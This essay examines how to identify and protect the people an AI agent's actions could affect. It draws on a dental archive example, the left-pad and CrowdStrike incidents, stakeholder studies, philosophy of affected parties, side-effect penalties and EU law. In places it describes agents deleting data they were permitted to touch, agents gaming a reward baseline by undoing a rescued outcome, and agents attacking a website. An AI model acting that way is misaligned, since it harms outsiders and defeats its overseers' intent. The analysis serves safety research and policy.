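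In practice, nobody knows the true recall before the deletion, because that would require a complete list of the affected parties. A technique that biologists use to count fish can give an estimate. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that, across all the firm's disks, the dependency records identify 20 real users and the logs identify 15, with 10 users in both. The logs have then found half of the users in the records. If they find other users equally well, there are about 30 in total:

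20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two sources have found 25 of an estimated 30 users, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that being in one source doesn't affect a user's chance of being in the other. It leaves out patients, who are in neither source, so the firm would be falsely confident if it treated the 30 as everyone who could be harmed.

### Left-pad and CrowdStrike

In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. He was protesting npm's decision to give the name of one of them to Kik, a messaging company. One of the others was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a chosen length. It had about 2.5 million downloads in the previous month.

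Programs that fetched left-pad from the registry whenever someone built or installed them began to fail, with hundreds of failures a minute by npm's account. Another programmer soon published a replacement under a different version number, but Babel, a widely used programming tool, and Atom, a text editor, relied on a small package called line-numbers, which required exactly the old version. The failures continued until npm restored that version, about two and a half hours after they began.

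Public files showed that Babel depended on line-numbers, which depended on left-pad, so a graph search would have found the chain. Many of the affected developers had never heard of left-pad, which was two or more steps away from their own code. The registry could not list the private company programs that used it, however, and the download count was the main sign of how many there might be. npm's rules now use both kinds of evidence. An owner can withdraw an older package only if no other public package depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner.

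CrowdStrike, a security company, had a much better list of the computers its software could affect. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon program, and many of them crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

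That percentage was a poor guide to the harm, because large organisations used the program on computers that ran essential services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for some 1.3 million passengers. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Even if CrowdStrike had listed every computer that would receive the update, achieving perfect recall at the first ring, it would have missed nearly everyone who was stranded at an airport.

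Checks of individual parts can miss this kind of fault. According to CrowdStrike's later review, the update used 21 pieces of input, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. The new update was the first to need that value, so the program tried to read memory it should not have touched.

In both cases, the people who made the change could have identified the direct dependents quite easily. Their larger mistake was misjudging how much else relied on those dependents. A search that stops at direct dependents should at least include an estimate of what those people and systems do for others.

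### Asking a language model for a list

The trace of the storage volume included patients only because somebody asked who relies on the clinics. A language model can suggest such groups in seconds, even if no file mentions them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of software that helps doctors take notes. It affects patients, families, carers, insurers and hospital administrators, even if none of them use it. The paper says that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem impossible, and recommends that designers identify the most consequential ones early.

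Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, tested how completely ChatGPT-3.5 could list a project's stakeholders. They gave it a NASA design challenge, a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres, and compared its answers in 25 separate conversations with their own list of 12 stakeholders. On average, it found 6.76 of the 12 (a recall of about 56 per cent). It also named 4.80 that were relevant but too specific, such as a particular laboratory, and 0.20 that were wrong. Precision was therefore about 57 per cent if the overly specific answers count as errors, and 98 per cent if they don't.

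The omissions are more useful than the averages. Every answer included NASA's administration and the mission's operators. About half left out the astronauts, sometimes because the model confused them with the committee that selects them. No answer included the environment the crew would have to survive in, even though the instructions said a stakeholder could be an environmental factor. The model also consistently missed the US government, which would pay for the mission.

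Repeating the question can help identify the astronauts. If each answer has an independent 50 per cent chance of including them, at least one of five answers will do so 97 per cent of the time. But none of the 25 answers included the environment, so asking five more times would probably be useless. Ofsa and Topcu suspect that the model had learned a habit of human engineers, who often forget stakeholders that are not people or organisations. ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models may do much better. The test also covered only one problem, and the researchers wrote the reference list themselves.

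In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) study whom biased AI systems could harm, and how. They first asked GPT-4 to list the stakeholders in two uses of AI, hiring and diagnosing disease, each time giving it a list for a bank's loan system as an example. For hiring, it listed 13 roles, including applicants, managers, regulators, applicants' families, trade unions and rival companies.

Eight of the 13 roles had a counterpart in the researchers' example. The bank's customers became job applicants, other banks became other companies, and families and society appeared in both. The five new roles were executives, data scientists, hiring managers, regulators and unions. Of these, only the unions were outsiders with no say in the system. Much of the model's apparent breadth may therefore have come from the example.

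The researchers then kept only four roles for each use, to make the survey manageable. For hiring, these were applicants, applicants from marginalised groups, the system's developer and the company. Combining the four roles with five kinds of bias and the two uses produced 40 short scenarios. In one, a company trains its hiring system mostly on records of men from elite universities. The researchers asked 251 students, and GPT-4 itself, to choose up to two harms that the person or group in each scenario was likely to suffer.

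Answers varied by role. People who imagined being patients most often chose damage to health and well-being, in up to 80 per cent of responses to a scenario, while those who imagined being job applicants mostly chose lost opportunities. For marginalised patients, stereotyping was the most common answer for four of the five kinds of bias. Respondents also thought hiring systems could harm their developers, who might, for example, lose control of a system that others use in ways it was not designed for.

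The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harm depended on the kind of bias in each of eight combinations of role and use. The evidence was strong for marginalised patients, and four other combinations passed a lenient test with a one-in-ten chance of a false positive. Each scenario had only 14 to 19 responses. Most respondents were students aged 18 to 25, few of whom could have run a hospital or developed its software.

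Tantalaki and colleagues also combined the students' answers with GPT-4's without comparing them, so the study does not measure how well the model judges harms. They did not check the model's list of roles against a complete one. *ECHO* supports the claim that people expect different harms for different roles more strongly than the claim that a language model can find all the roles. It also shows that a later step can undo a broad search, since the model suggested families and unions but the survey did not include them.

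Two other studies suggest how far models can help once a group has been named. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams used a "futures wheel", in which they wrote down the immediate consequences of a technology, then the consequences of those, through three rings. This resembles a graph search, except that people imagine the links. AI assistance improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but not of a system for allocating donated kidneys. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may help less when a task demands deep expertise.

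*DOCKET* (2026), a test based on public comments about proposed US regulations, compared what models write on behalf of a group with what its members write. Experience was the basis for 0.8 per cent of the models' claims and 5.8 per cent of people's. Procedural points made up 60 per cent of the models' claims and 16 per cent of people's. Telling a model to write as a trade union changed its position but did little to make it raise the topics that real unions had raised. A model listing the people an action could affect might likewise include patients but attribute a compliance department's concerns to them.

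Designers have tried to correct for both weaknesses. The tool in *The Empty Chair* (2025) uses GPT-4o to suggest, from the transcript of a discussion, three people whose perspectives are missing, including at least one with little interest in the topic. Asking who is missing is a useful second question, but the tool always suggests three people, even if the group has overlooked nobody or many more than three. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a tool that finds reports of past incidents similar to a proposed use of AI and helps designers explore and edit lists of stakeholders and harms. Past incidents give the suggestions some factual basis, but they help less with harms that nobody has reported.

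None of these tools could have predicted from general knowledge about dentistry that a particular billing company reads a particular disk each month. That fact is in the firm's logs and calendar. It makes most sense to treat a model's list as a set of possibilities to check. If insurers are on the list, the agent can look for an insurer's account in the log or ask the firm whether any insurer uses the archive.

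### When the trail leaves the organisation

The log shows that the billing company reads the archive, but the firm's own records don't show what that company does with the data or who relies on the results. Dependencies are even harder to trace when the reader is another company's AI agent, which may pass the data to a third company.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts these systems into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents deal with one another over public infrastructure that no central authority governs. At each successive tier, more of the controls are out of reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. The framework identifies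 who can act on each risk, and warns that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

The tiers also give a rough guide to how far a trace can go, though Reid and colleagues designed them for choosing controls. A firm that runs every agent can search all their logs. A firm in a federation can see only what its partners agree to share, so it should negotiate access to their dependency records before joining. On the open internet, a publisher may know that strangers downloaded its code 2.5 million times but have no way to ask them what they built with it.

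Reid and colleagues focus on interactions between agents and mostly exclude those between agents and people. A firm could therefore apply their framework to its coding agent and the billing company's agent, settle who controls what, and still need someone to ask how the agents' actions could affect the patients.

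## Parties who cannot be identified in advance

A firm that searched every log and questioned every partner would still not have a complete list of the people its agent could affect. Two philosophers have given reasons to think that nobody could compile one. Robert Goodin argued that who is affected depends on what the actor decides, and James Lenman argued that most of an action's consequences are too remote for anyone to know. They were not writing about AI, and their arguments are not a reason for an agent to stop looking. But if they are right, some protections must cover people whom no search will find.

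### When the list depends on the decision

Political theorists have long argued about who should have a vote on what. One popular answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Many of the writers they introduce apply it to companies and individuals as well as governments.

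Goodin found a circle in the principle, which he described in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people entitled to take part in a decision are those whom it affects.
2. Whom it affects depends on which option wins.
3. No option has won until somebody has decided.
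4. Therefore, nobody can tell who is entitled to take part until the decision is over.

Lagerspetz imagines a choice between two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If only actual effects count, A alone should have had a say if the first option wins, and B alone if the second does. Most people would say that both had an interest in the choice. Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Since a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to anything else, he concludes that in principle virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything, though he admits that this isn't practical.

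Lagerspetz objects that the principle then no longer helps to draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. If the whole world can't vote on something, it doesn't follow that a nation should, because the reasons against asking the world may also apply to the nation.

He also rejects Goodin's claim that including unaffected people does no harm. Goodin supposes that people with no stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out and the people with a stake would decide. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and trivial interests. But even random votes could change the result. Suppose 1,000 affected people vote 600 to 400, and a million unaffected people vote at random. The random votes would typically leave a surplus of several hundred on one side, and would overturn the majority of 200 about 42 per cent of the time.

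Other writers have proposed limits on the principle. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to take. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends counting only people who are actually affected, and argues that the principle identifies the people to whom decision makers owe a justification. Fung and Gray mention a form of influence weaker than voting, in which decision makers have a duty to review how their decisions affect people's interests. This duty is the closest to what an agent needs, since the agent has to consider the clinics but doesn't have to poll them.

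Hultin Rosenberg's restriction also lets someone deciding on one action avoid the circularity. An agent can list the options it has the authority and ability to take, identify the foreseeably affected parties for each, and combine the lists. Moving the records on the dental firm's storage volume to a cheaper provider could spare the parties whom deletion would harm, but another company would then hold patients' records. If the agent doesn't think of this option until halfway through the task, it has to search for affected parties again, because moving the records creates a privacy risk that deleting the volume didn't. Goodin's argument still applies in part, because the list can only be as complete as the set of options, and an agent can always think of another option.

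### Consequences nobody can predict

Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) is an attack on consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* divides the argument into numbered premises, which in shortened form are:

1. Actions that change who is born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can predict.
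2. Many important actions change who is born, and a great many trivial ones help to bring such changes about.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore "a drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences.
4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
5. But people can tell that some acts are wrong, such as Hitler's starting the Holocaust.
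6. Therefore, consequentialism is false.

Trivial actions could change who is born. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child does is then among the effects of stopping to help. An AI agent might change the future just as much by sending an engineer an email at 5:29 instead of 5:31.

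The problem also arises for non-consequentialists because, as Greaves says, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. If foreseeable effects are only a tiny share of an action's total effects, it is hard to see why an agent should list the parties it can foreseeably affect.

### Why remote effects can drop out of a decision

Greaves accepts much of this. She rejects the idea that effects fade with time, because the effects of a different child being born tend to grow. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects eventually cancel out. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will typically be several hundred units from zero. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another once all consequences are counted.

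She replies that people can choose sensibly without that confidence by comparing expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If the two probabilities are equal, they don't affect the comparison. The actual remote effects may be huge, but only foreseeable effects change which act has the higher expected value.

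Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. In an example Greaves discusses, someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The probability that its cover is red is a half if the possibilities are red and not red, but a fifth if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour.

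Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks that narrower versions hold and that people can often recognise where they apply. One such case is the possibility that helping someone might produce a tyrant, because every reason to think so is matched by an exactly parallel reason to think that walking past might produce one. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that a human life doesn't become less valuable because unknown lives may also be at stake, so the reasons people do know about remain just as strong.

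Greaves admits that indifference can't settle what she calls complex cases, where there are real reasons to expect the remote effects of one act to be better and real reasons of a different kind to expect them to be worse. Nothing makes the two sets of reasons symmetrical. Her example, in her lecture slides, is a donation to a malaria charity. If $3,000 saves a child, it buys about 60 years of healthy life. But saving the child may also affect population, politics and wealth, and the good or harm from those effects probably outweighs the 60 years. She considers using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, but different figures in the range can favour different acts, and she doesn't settle what a person should then do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than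 she believes.

If an agent publishes a fix for a security flaw, everyone who installs it is safer, but attackers can study the fix to learn how to break into systems that don't have it yet. The benefit and the risk are different kinds of reason, but a developer can at least estimate how quickly users install updates.

In a footnote, Greaves counts even very unlikely effects as foreseeable if the choice changes their probability in a definite way. Harm to an unknown user of the storage volume meets this condition. Deleting the volume could destroy such a user's record, and leaving it alone carries no matching risk that would cancel this one. The agent therefore has a reason to protect this user without knowing who it is.

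The firm also has a reason to delete the records, since thieves could steal them. It can estimate how often similar archives leak, so it is not clueless about this risk, and it can reduce the risk by encrypting the records. The unknown user therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on a name.

### Protecting a class of people

One method is to describe people by their relation to the thing the agent will change. For the storage volume, the classes might be anyone who reads it, anyone its records describe, and anyone who would need it to restore lost data. The firm can then turn each description into a condition for the agent to test. For readers, the condition might be that every request for a record returns the same record as before the change. Meeting this condition protects both the billing company and a receptionist who downloads one file each spring, even if the agent doesn't know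 about either. For people described in the records, the condition might be that nobody gains access to them.

A condition protects only what someone thought to include. The software engineer Hyrum Wright observed that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each visible feature of its behaviour, whatever its makers promised. Suppose the agent moves the archive to cheap storage that takes five hours to return a file. The records are the same, but a dentist who needs one during an appointment can't wait that long.

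One person can also speak for a group whose members can't yet be identified. Lagerspetz notes that unborn people can't take part in a decision, but someone can be appointed to represent their interests. This may improve the result, even though it gives the unborn no rights. A firm might similarly ask one employee to argue on behalf of anyone who could need an old record. This would be most useful when the agent proposes a general rule for deleting disks, since nobody could argue over thousands of deletions one by one.

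### Notices that find unknown owners

In the United States, anyone who plans to dig can call 811 or file a request online a few days beforehand. A regional centre looks up which pipeline, power and telephone companies have registered lines near the site and forwards the notice to them, so the person digging doesn't have to know who owns the lines. Those companies send someone to mark the lines with paint or flags.

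The Common Ground Alliance, an industry body that works to prevent such accidents, collected reports of nearly 190,000 cases of damage for 2023. It estimates that this damage costs the country about $30 billion a year. In about a quarter of the 2023 cases, nobody had notified the centre first. Late or inaccurate marking was another common cause. The centres also can't forward a notice to someone who never registered, and many private lines, such as a gas pipe from a house to an outdoor grill, aren't registered.

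A cloud provider could offer a similar service for storage. The billing company would register its interest in the volume, and the provider would forward it a notice before any deletion. The agent would only need to learn that someone had objected, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal its customers' names. But because agents can send notices so easily, the notices could cause the same fatigue as constant approval requests unless the provider required them only for changes that are hard to reverse.

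Where there is no register, an actor can publish a notice. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a bank had pooled the money of 113 trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue over how the bank had managed the fund, but the bank had announced the hearing only in a newspaper. The U.S. Supreme Court held that newspaper notice was enough for beneficiaries whom the bank couldn't identify or locate with reasonable effort, but that the bank should have sent letters to those whose addresses it had.

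Justice Jackson added that if notice reaches most of the people with an interest in objecting, their objections are likely to protect the others too. By this reasoning, writing to the 40 clinics might protect all 60,000 patients, because one clinic's objection could save the whole archive. This works only if the clinics want what the patients want, and a clinic that had made a serious mistake might want the evidence to disappear.

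### Staged release and recovery windows

A staged release sends a change to a few users first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before the company could stop the release. After the failure, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages.

A small stage can catch faults that affect everyone but may miss rare ones. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, a stage with 100 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing even one case. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3,000 users. The stage also has to last long enough for users to notice a failure. Most users who rely on a service once a month, as the billing company does, won't notice one within a week.

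The same problem affects recovery windows, the time during which a firm can still restore something its agent has deleted. Suppose a user reads the volume once every T days, and the agent deletes it at a random point between two readings. If the window lasts W days, the chance that the user discovers the loss in time is:

P = W ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

With a 31-day window, the billing company will discover a failed reading before the window closes, though perhaps only just. A user who reads the volume once a year has about an 8 per cent chance of discovering the loss in time, and a patient who returns to the dentist after two years has about a 4 per cent chance. The firm should make the window long enough for the slowest user whose loss would be serious. For treatment records, that probably means keeping a cheap copy for years.

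Undoing a command doesn't always undo its effects. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring a file doesn't recall a software release that others have already copied. An agent can easily correct a mistake in a shopping cart, but if it buys a nonrefundable ticket by mistake, the passenger may need compensation. Shi and DiFranzo recommend deciding before deployment whether each type of action can be reversed, paused or compensated for, and requiring stronger checks before any action that allows none of these.

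### A way to complain

Some people will discover the harm only after every warning and recovery window has passed, so they need a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an outsider can quote. The affected person should be able to see what the agent did to them, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. They shouldn't need the original instructions or the agent's full log, which may contain other people's private data. The organisation must keep the evidence long enough for someone to discover the problem, but not indefinitely.

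In their 2026 audit of 63 public documents about agents, Shi and DiFranzo also checked whether each one acknowledged effects on third parties, and compared this with whether it explained how anyone could challenge an action:

| | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A means of challenge | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Only one document described a clear way to challenge an action, and it was a paper about designing contestable AI in general, not a description of a running agent. So at least 29 of the 30 documents that clearly acknowledged effects on outsiders gave them no clear way to contest an action.

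The exact numbers are uncertain. One main coder judged the documents, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by an independent second coder. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. But even if a second coder had upgraded a third of the partial cases, only about ten documents would have had a clear means of challenge.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

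A complaint also has to reach the right organisation. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, the victim can see what an agent did, but not whose account was behind it. The company that hosts the agent's language model has logs linked to accounts, but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies were investigating separately, and Hugging Face learned whose agents they were only when the investigations connected.

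The paper proposes a way to match the records:

1. The victim reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. It could be a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
3. The agent reads the message and passes the code to its language model, so the code appears in the hosting company's log.
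4. The authorised body gives the hosting company the code and a narrow time window.
5. The hosting company searches its logs and finds the matching session and account.

The code's last six characters have about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so an accidental match is unlikely. But an owner who wants to hide can use software that rewrites every message before the model sees it. For such owners, the paper proposes canaries made from the meaning of a message, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The owner can't remove these without removing information the agent needs. The paper reports near-perfect detection with simple codes when nobody tries to evade them, and says the meaning-based canaries withstand attempts at evasion.

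The method doesn't cover agents whose language models run entirely on computers their owners control, and it assumes that the hosting company keeps logs and searches them honestly. It also requires the agent to read something new. The method therefore suits an agent that keeps sending spam or overloading a website, because there is time to plant a code. An agent that deletes an archive may finish in a second and never return. The clinics would then have to rely on the cloud provider's records, which show the account that gave the command.

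### Penalties for side effects

All these protections limit an agent from outside. Researchers have also tried to change an agent's goals so that it avoids side effects (changes its task didn't call for) without needing a list of who might be harmed.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an agent for changing what it could achieve later. They give it a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each goal after that action, and how well it could if it did nothing instead. In simplified form, the score for action a is:

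score(a) = R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i afterwards, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal for the storage volume is being able to restore the clinics' records, and λ is 1:

| Action | Task reward | Ability to restore afterwards | Penalty | Score |
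|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Copy, then delete | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the agent would delete the volume. With it, copying first is best for any λ between about 0.11 and 18, so the exact weight hardly matters here. Below that range the agent deletes the records, and above it the agent does nothing.

The goal in this example came from someone who already knew that the records mattered. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals also worked in small simulated grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach an exit and could get there faster by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be permanently stuck. The penalised agent took a longer route that left the box movable. Many random goals are harder to achieve once a box is stuck, so the agent didn't need to know why anyone might want to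 move it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got good results with a single random goal in SafeLife, a larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life.

The method measures the agent's own abilities, which may differ from other people's. If the agent copies the archive to a folder that only it can open, the score stays at 0.85 because the agent can still restore the records, even though the clinics have lost their access.

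Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) deal with this in *Be Considerate* by rewarding an agent for what others will be able to do. When the agent finishes, it receives a bonus based on the value that other agents could obtain from the state it leaves behind:

total reward = α₁ × task reward + α₂ × E[V(final state)]

V is how well another agent could do from the final state, E is the average over the goals that other agents might have, and α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. The other agents can include people as well as software. A variant ignores improvements and penalises only losses.

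If both weights are 1 and someone will certainly need the records, the totals are 1.0 for deleting the volume, 1.85 for copying first and 1.0 for leaving it alone. Copying again scores highest, as long as the clinics can open the copy. But if there is only a 2 per cent chance that anyone will need the records, copying scores 0.9 + 0.019 = 0.919. Deleting the volume still scores 1.0, so the agent deletes it. It would copy the records first only if α₂ were above about 5.3. A designer therefore has to set α₂ high enough to reflect how much an unlikely user could lose. The designer also has to include reading old records among the goals that other agents might have, but doesn't need to know who would read them.

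### What to compare with

A penalty for changing things needs a baseline, the state that counts as no change. Choosing a baseline is difficult in the same way as choosing a default when defining harm, and each obvious choice can make the agent behave strangely.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, but the world also changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. If the clinics upload new records while the agent is working, the agent could reduce its penalty by blocking the uploads.

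Another option is to compare the outcome with the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent told to renew an expiring disk might renew it and then erase the records, because they would have disappeared if it had done nothing.

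Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for putting it back. But an agent that has opened a customer database to the public has no reason to close it, because doing nothing would leave it open. Doing nothing can also be dangerous halfway through a task. If an agent is moving a hospital's records from one server to another, stopping in the middle could leave doctors unable to get the records from either server.

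### Protecting things nobody wants

A penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes will also protect things nobody wants. An agent with random goals may value the ability to recover an old temporary file as much as the ability to recover a treatment history. If deleting a temporary file earns a reward of 0.01 and incurs a penalty of 0.02, the agent will leave every such file in place. Lowering λ would let it delete them, but would also weaken the protection for the archive. Turner and colleagues' formula would even penalise an agent for installing a backup system that made records easier to restore, because gains count as changes too.

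*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) describes looking for evidence of what people want in how they have left their surroundings. If a vase stands unbroken in a room where people often walk, they have probably been taking care to avoid it. An agent could infer from forty carefully labelled folders that somebody values the archive. This works less well for things that survive without effort, such as files on a disk, which can last for years whether or not their owners value them.

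### From simulated worlds to language models

Neither kind of penalty has become an established way to train or run language-model agents. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five parts of an agent's objective. The paper mainly proves results about when such an agent would accept human correction, and these don't show that the penalty would protect outsiders from an agent working in a company's cloud account.

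Recent work on language-model agents more often uses a check before risky actions than a penalty. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of SABER, a 2025 system that verifies any step that would change something before the agent takes it. Such a check is easier to add to an existing agent because it only has to recognise actions that change something, while a penalty requires numbers for what everyone could still do after each possible action.

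An agent in a simple simulated world can learn those numbers by trying each action many times, but developers wouldn't let an agent practise by deleting real archives. A language model could estimate the numbers instead, but if it has no information that the billing company exists, it will count the company's loss as zero. Developers could also let an agent practise on a simulated copy of a firm's systems, though the copy would include only the users they knew about.

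## What laws, standards and developers' instructions require

Penalties for side effects are still mostly a research topic, but lawmakers, standards bodies and AI developers have already written rules about whom to consider. Most of these rules apply to a whole AI system rather than a single action, and call for an organisation to study the system before use, often months before the agent faces a particular decision.

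Two of the rules are articles of the European Union's AI Act and are binding, while the others are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42005 is an international standard for impact assessments, which are documented studies of whom a system could affect and how. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OECD has published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, and IMDA has updated its framework for agents.

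| Rules | Who must act | Whom they must consider | When | How far along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk | Throughout the system's life | Intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems | Categories of people likely to be affected | Before first use, with updates | Effects of use in that setting |
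| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Directly and indirectly affected parties | Throughout the system's life | Includes unintended uses |
| NIST framework | Organisations that develop or use AI | People, communities, organisations and society | Before deciding to proceed, then repeatedly | Includes people who never use the system |
| OECD guidance | Suppliers, developers and business users | People whom the business or its partners could harm | Regularly, and after significant changes | Through business relationships |
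| IMDA framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No set list | Before deployment, then continuously | Includes outside systems the agent can reach |

### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 9 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not those people use the system. It must consider the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The article covers only risks that better design or better information could reduce.

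Article 27 adds a duty for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe the categories of people it is likely to affect, the harms those people could suffer, and what the organisation will do if the harms occur. A council could write "people applying for housing benefit" without naming anyone. The article exempts systems that manage critical infrastructure, although an agent that runs part of a power grid could affect everyone who uses electricity there. The provider of such an agent must still follow Article 9.

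Neither article applies yet. The duties for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027. Article 9 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

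Whether EU law treats an agent as high-risk depends on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that is high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it summarises meeting notes. A company that sells a general-purpose agent can't predict every use. The paper advises such companies either to rule out high-risk uses, through technical limits as well as contracts, or to design for the strictest rules that their customers' foreseeable uses could trigger.

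The dental firm's coding agent probably falls outside both articles, because cutting cloud costs is not a high-risk use, even though a deletion could affect the treatment of 60,000 patients. More broadly, Nannini and colleagues find no general EU law that requires the maker of an agent to ensure, before release, that it won't harm people in normal operation if the agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act can apply to such an agent, but it deals with security, and an agent that deletes the wrong disk with valid permission hasn't broken into anything.

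The gap is narrower for the patients than this suggests. If the clinics were in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require the firm to protect personal data against accidental loss. If the firm lost the archive, it would have to tell the clinics promptly, and they would usually have 72 hours to tell a regulator. The billing company has no comparable protection, because the GDPR does not cover data about organisations.

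The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let some people claim compensation after they are harmed by a defective product, including software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They can claim for injuries, and for the loss of data they didn't use professionally. A patient who received the wrong treatment might therefore have a claim, but a clinic couldn't use the directive to claim for the loss of its archive.

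### Different definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, comes closest to calling for a list of affected parties. According to Nannini and colleagues, it advises organisations to identify those affected directly and indirectly, and to consider unintended uses. Because it is guidance, following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

They also find that the standard has no method for assessing agents that delegate to other agents. Suppose the dental firm assesses a supervising agent whose stated purpose is to cut cloud costs. The supervisor delegates storage to a second agent, which deletes the volume. The firm's assessment could be accurate about the supervisor and still omit the billing company, because the supervisor's stated purpose doesn't mention deleting archives. If the second agent calls a third, the assessor has to start again with the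 third agent's tools and the people those tools could affect.

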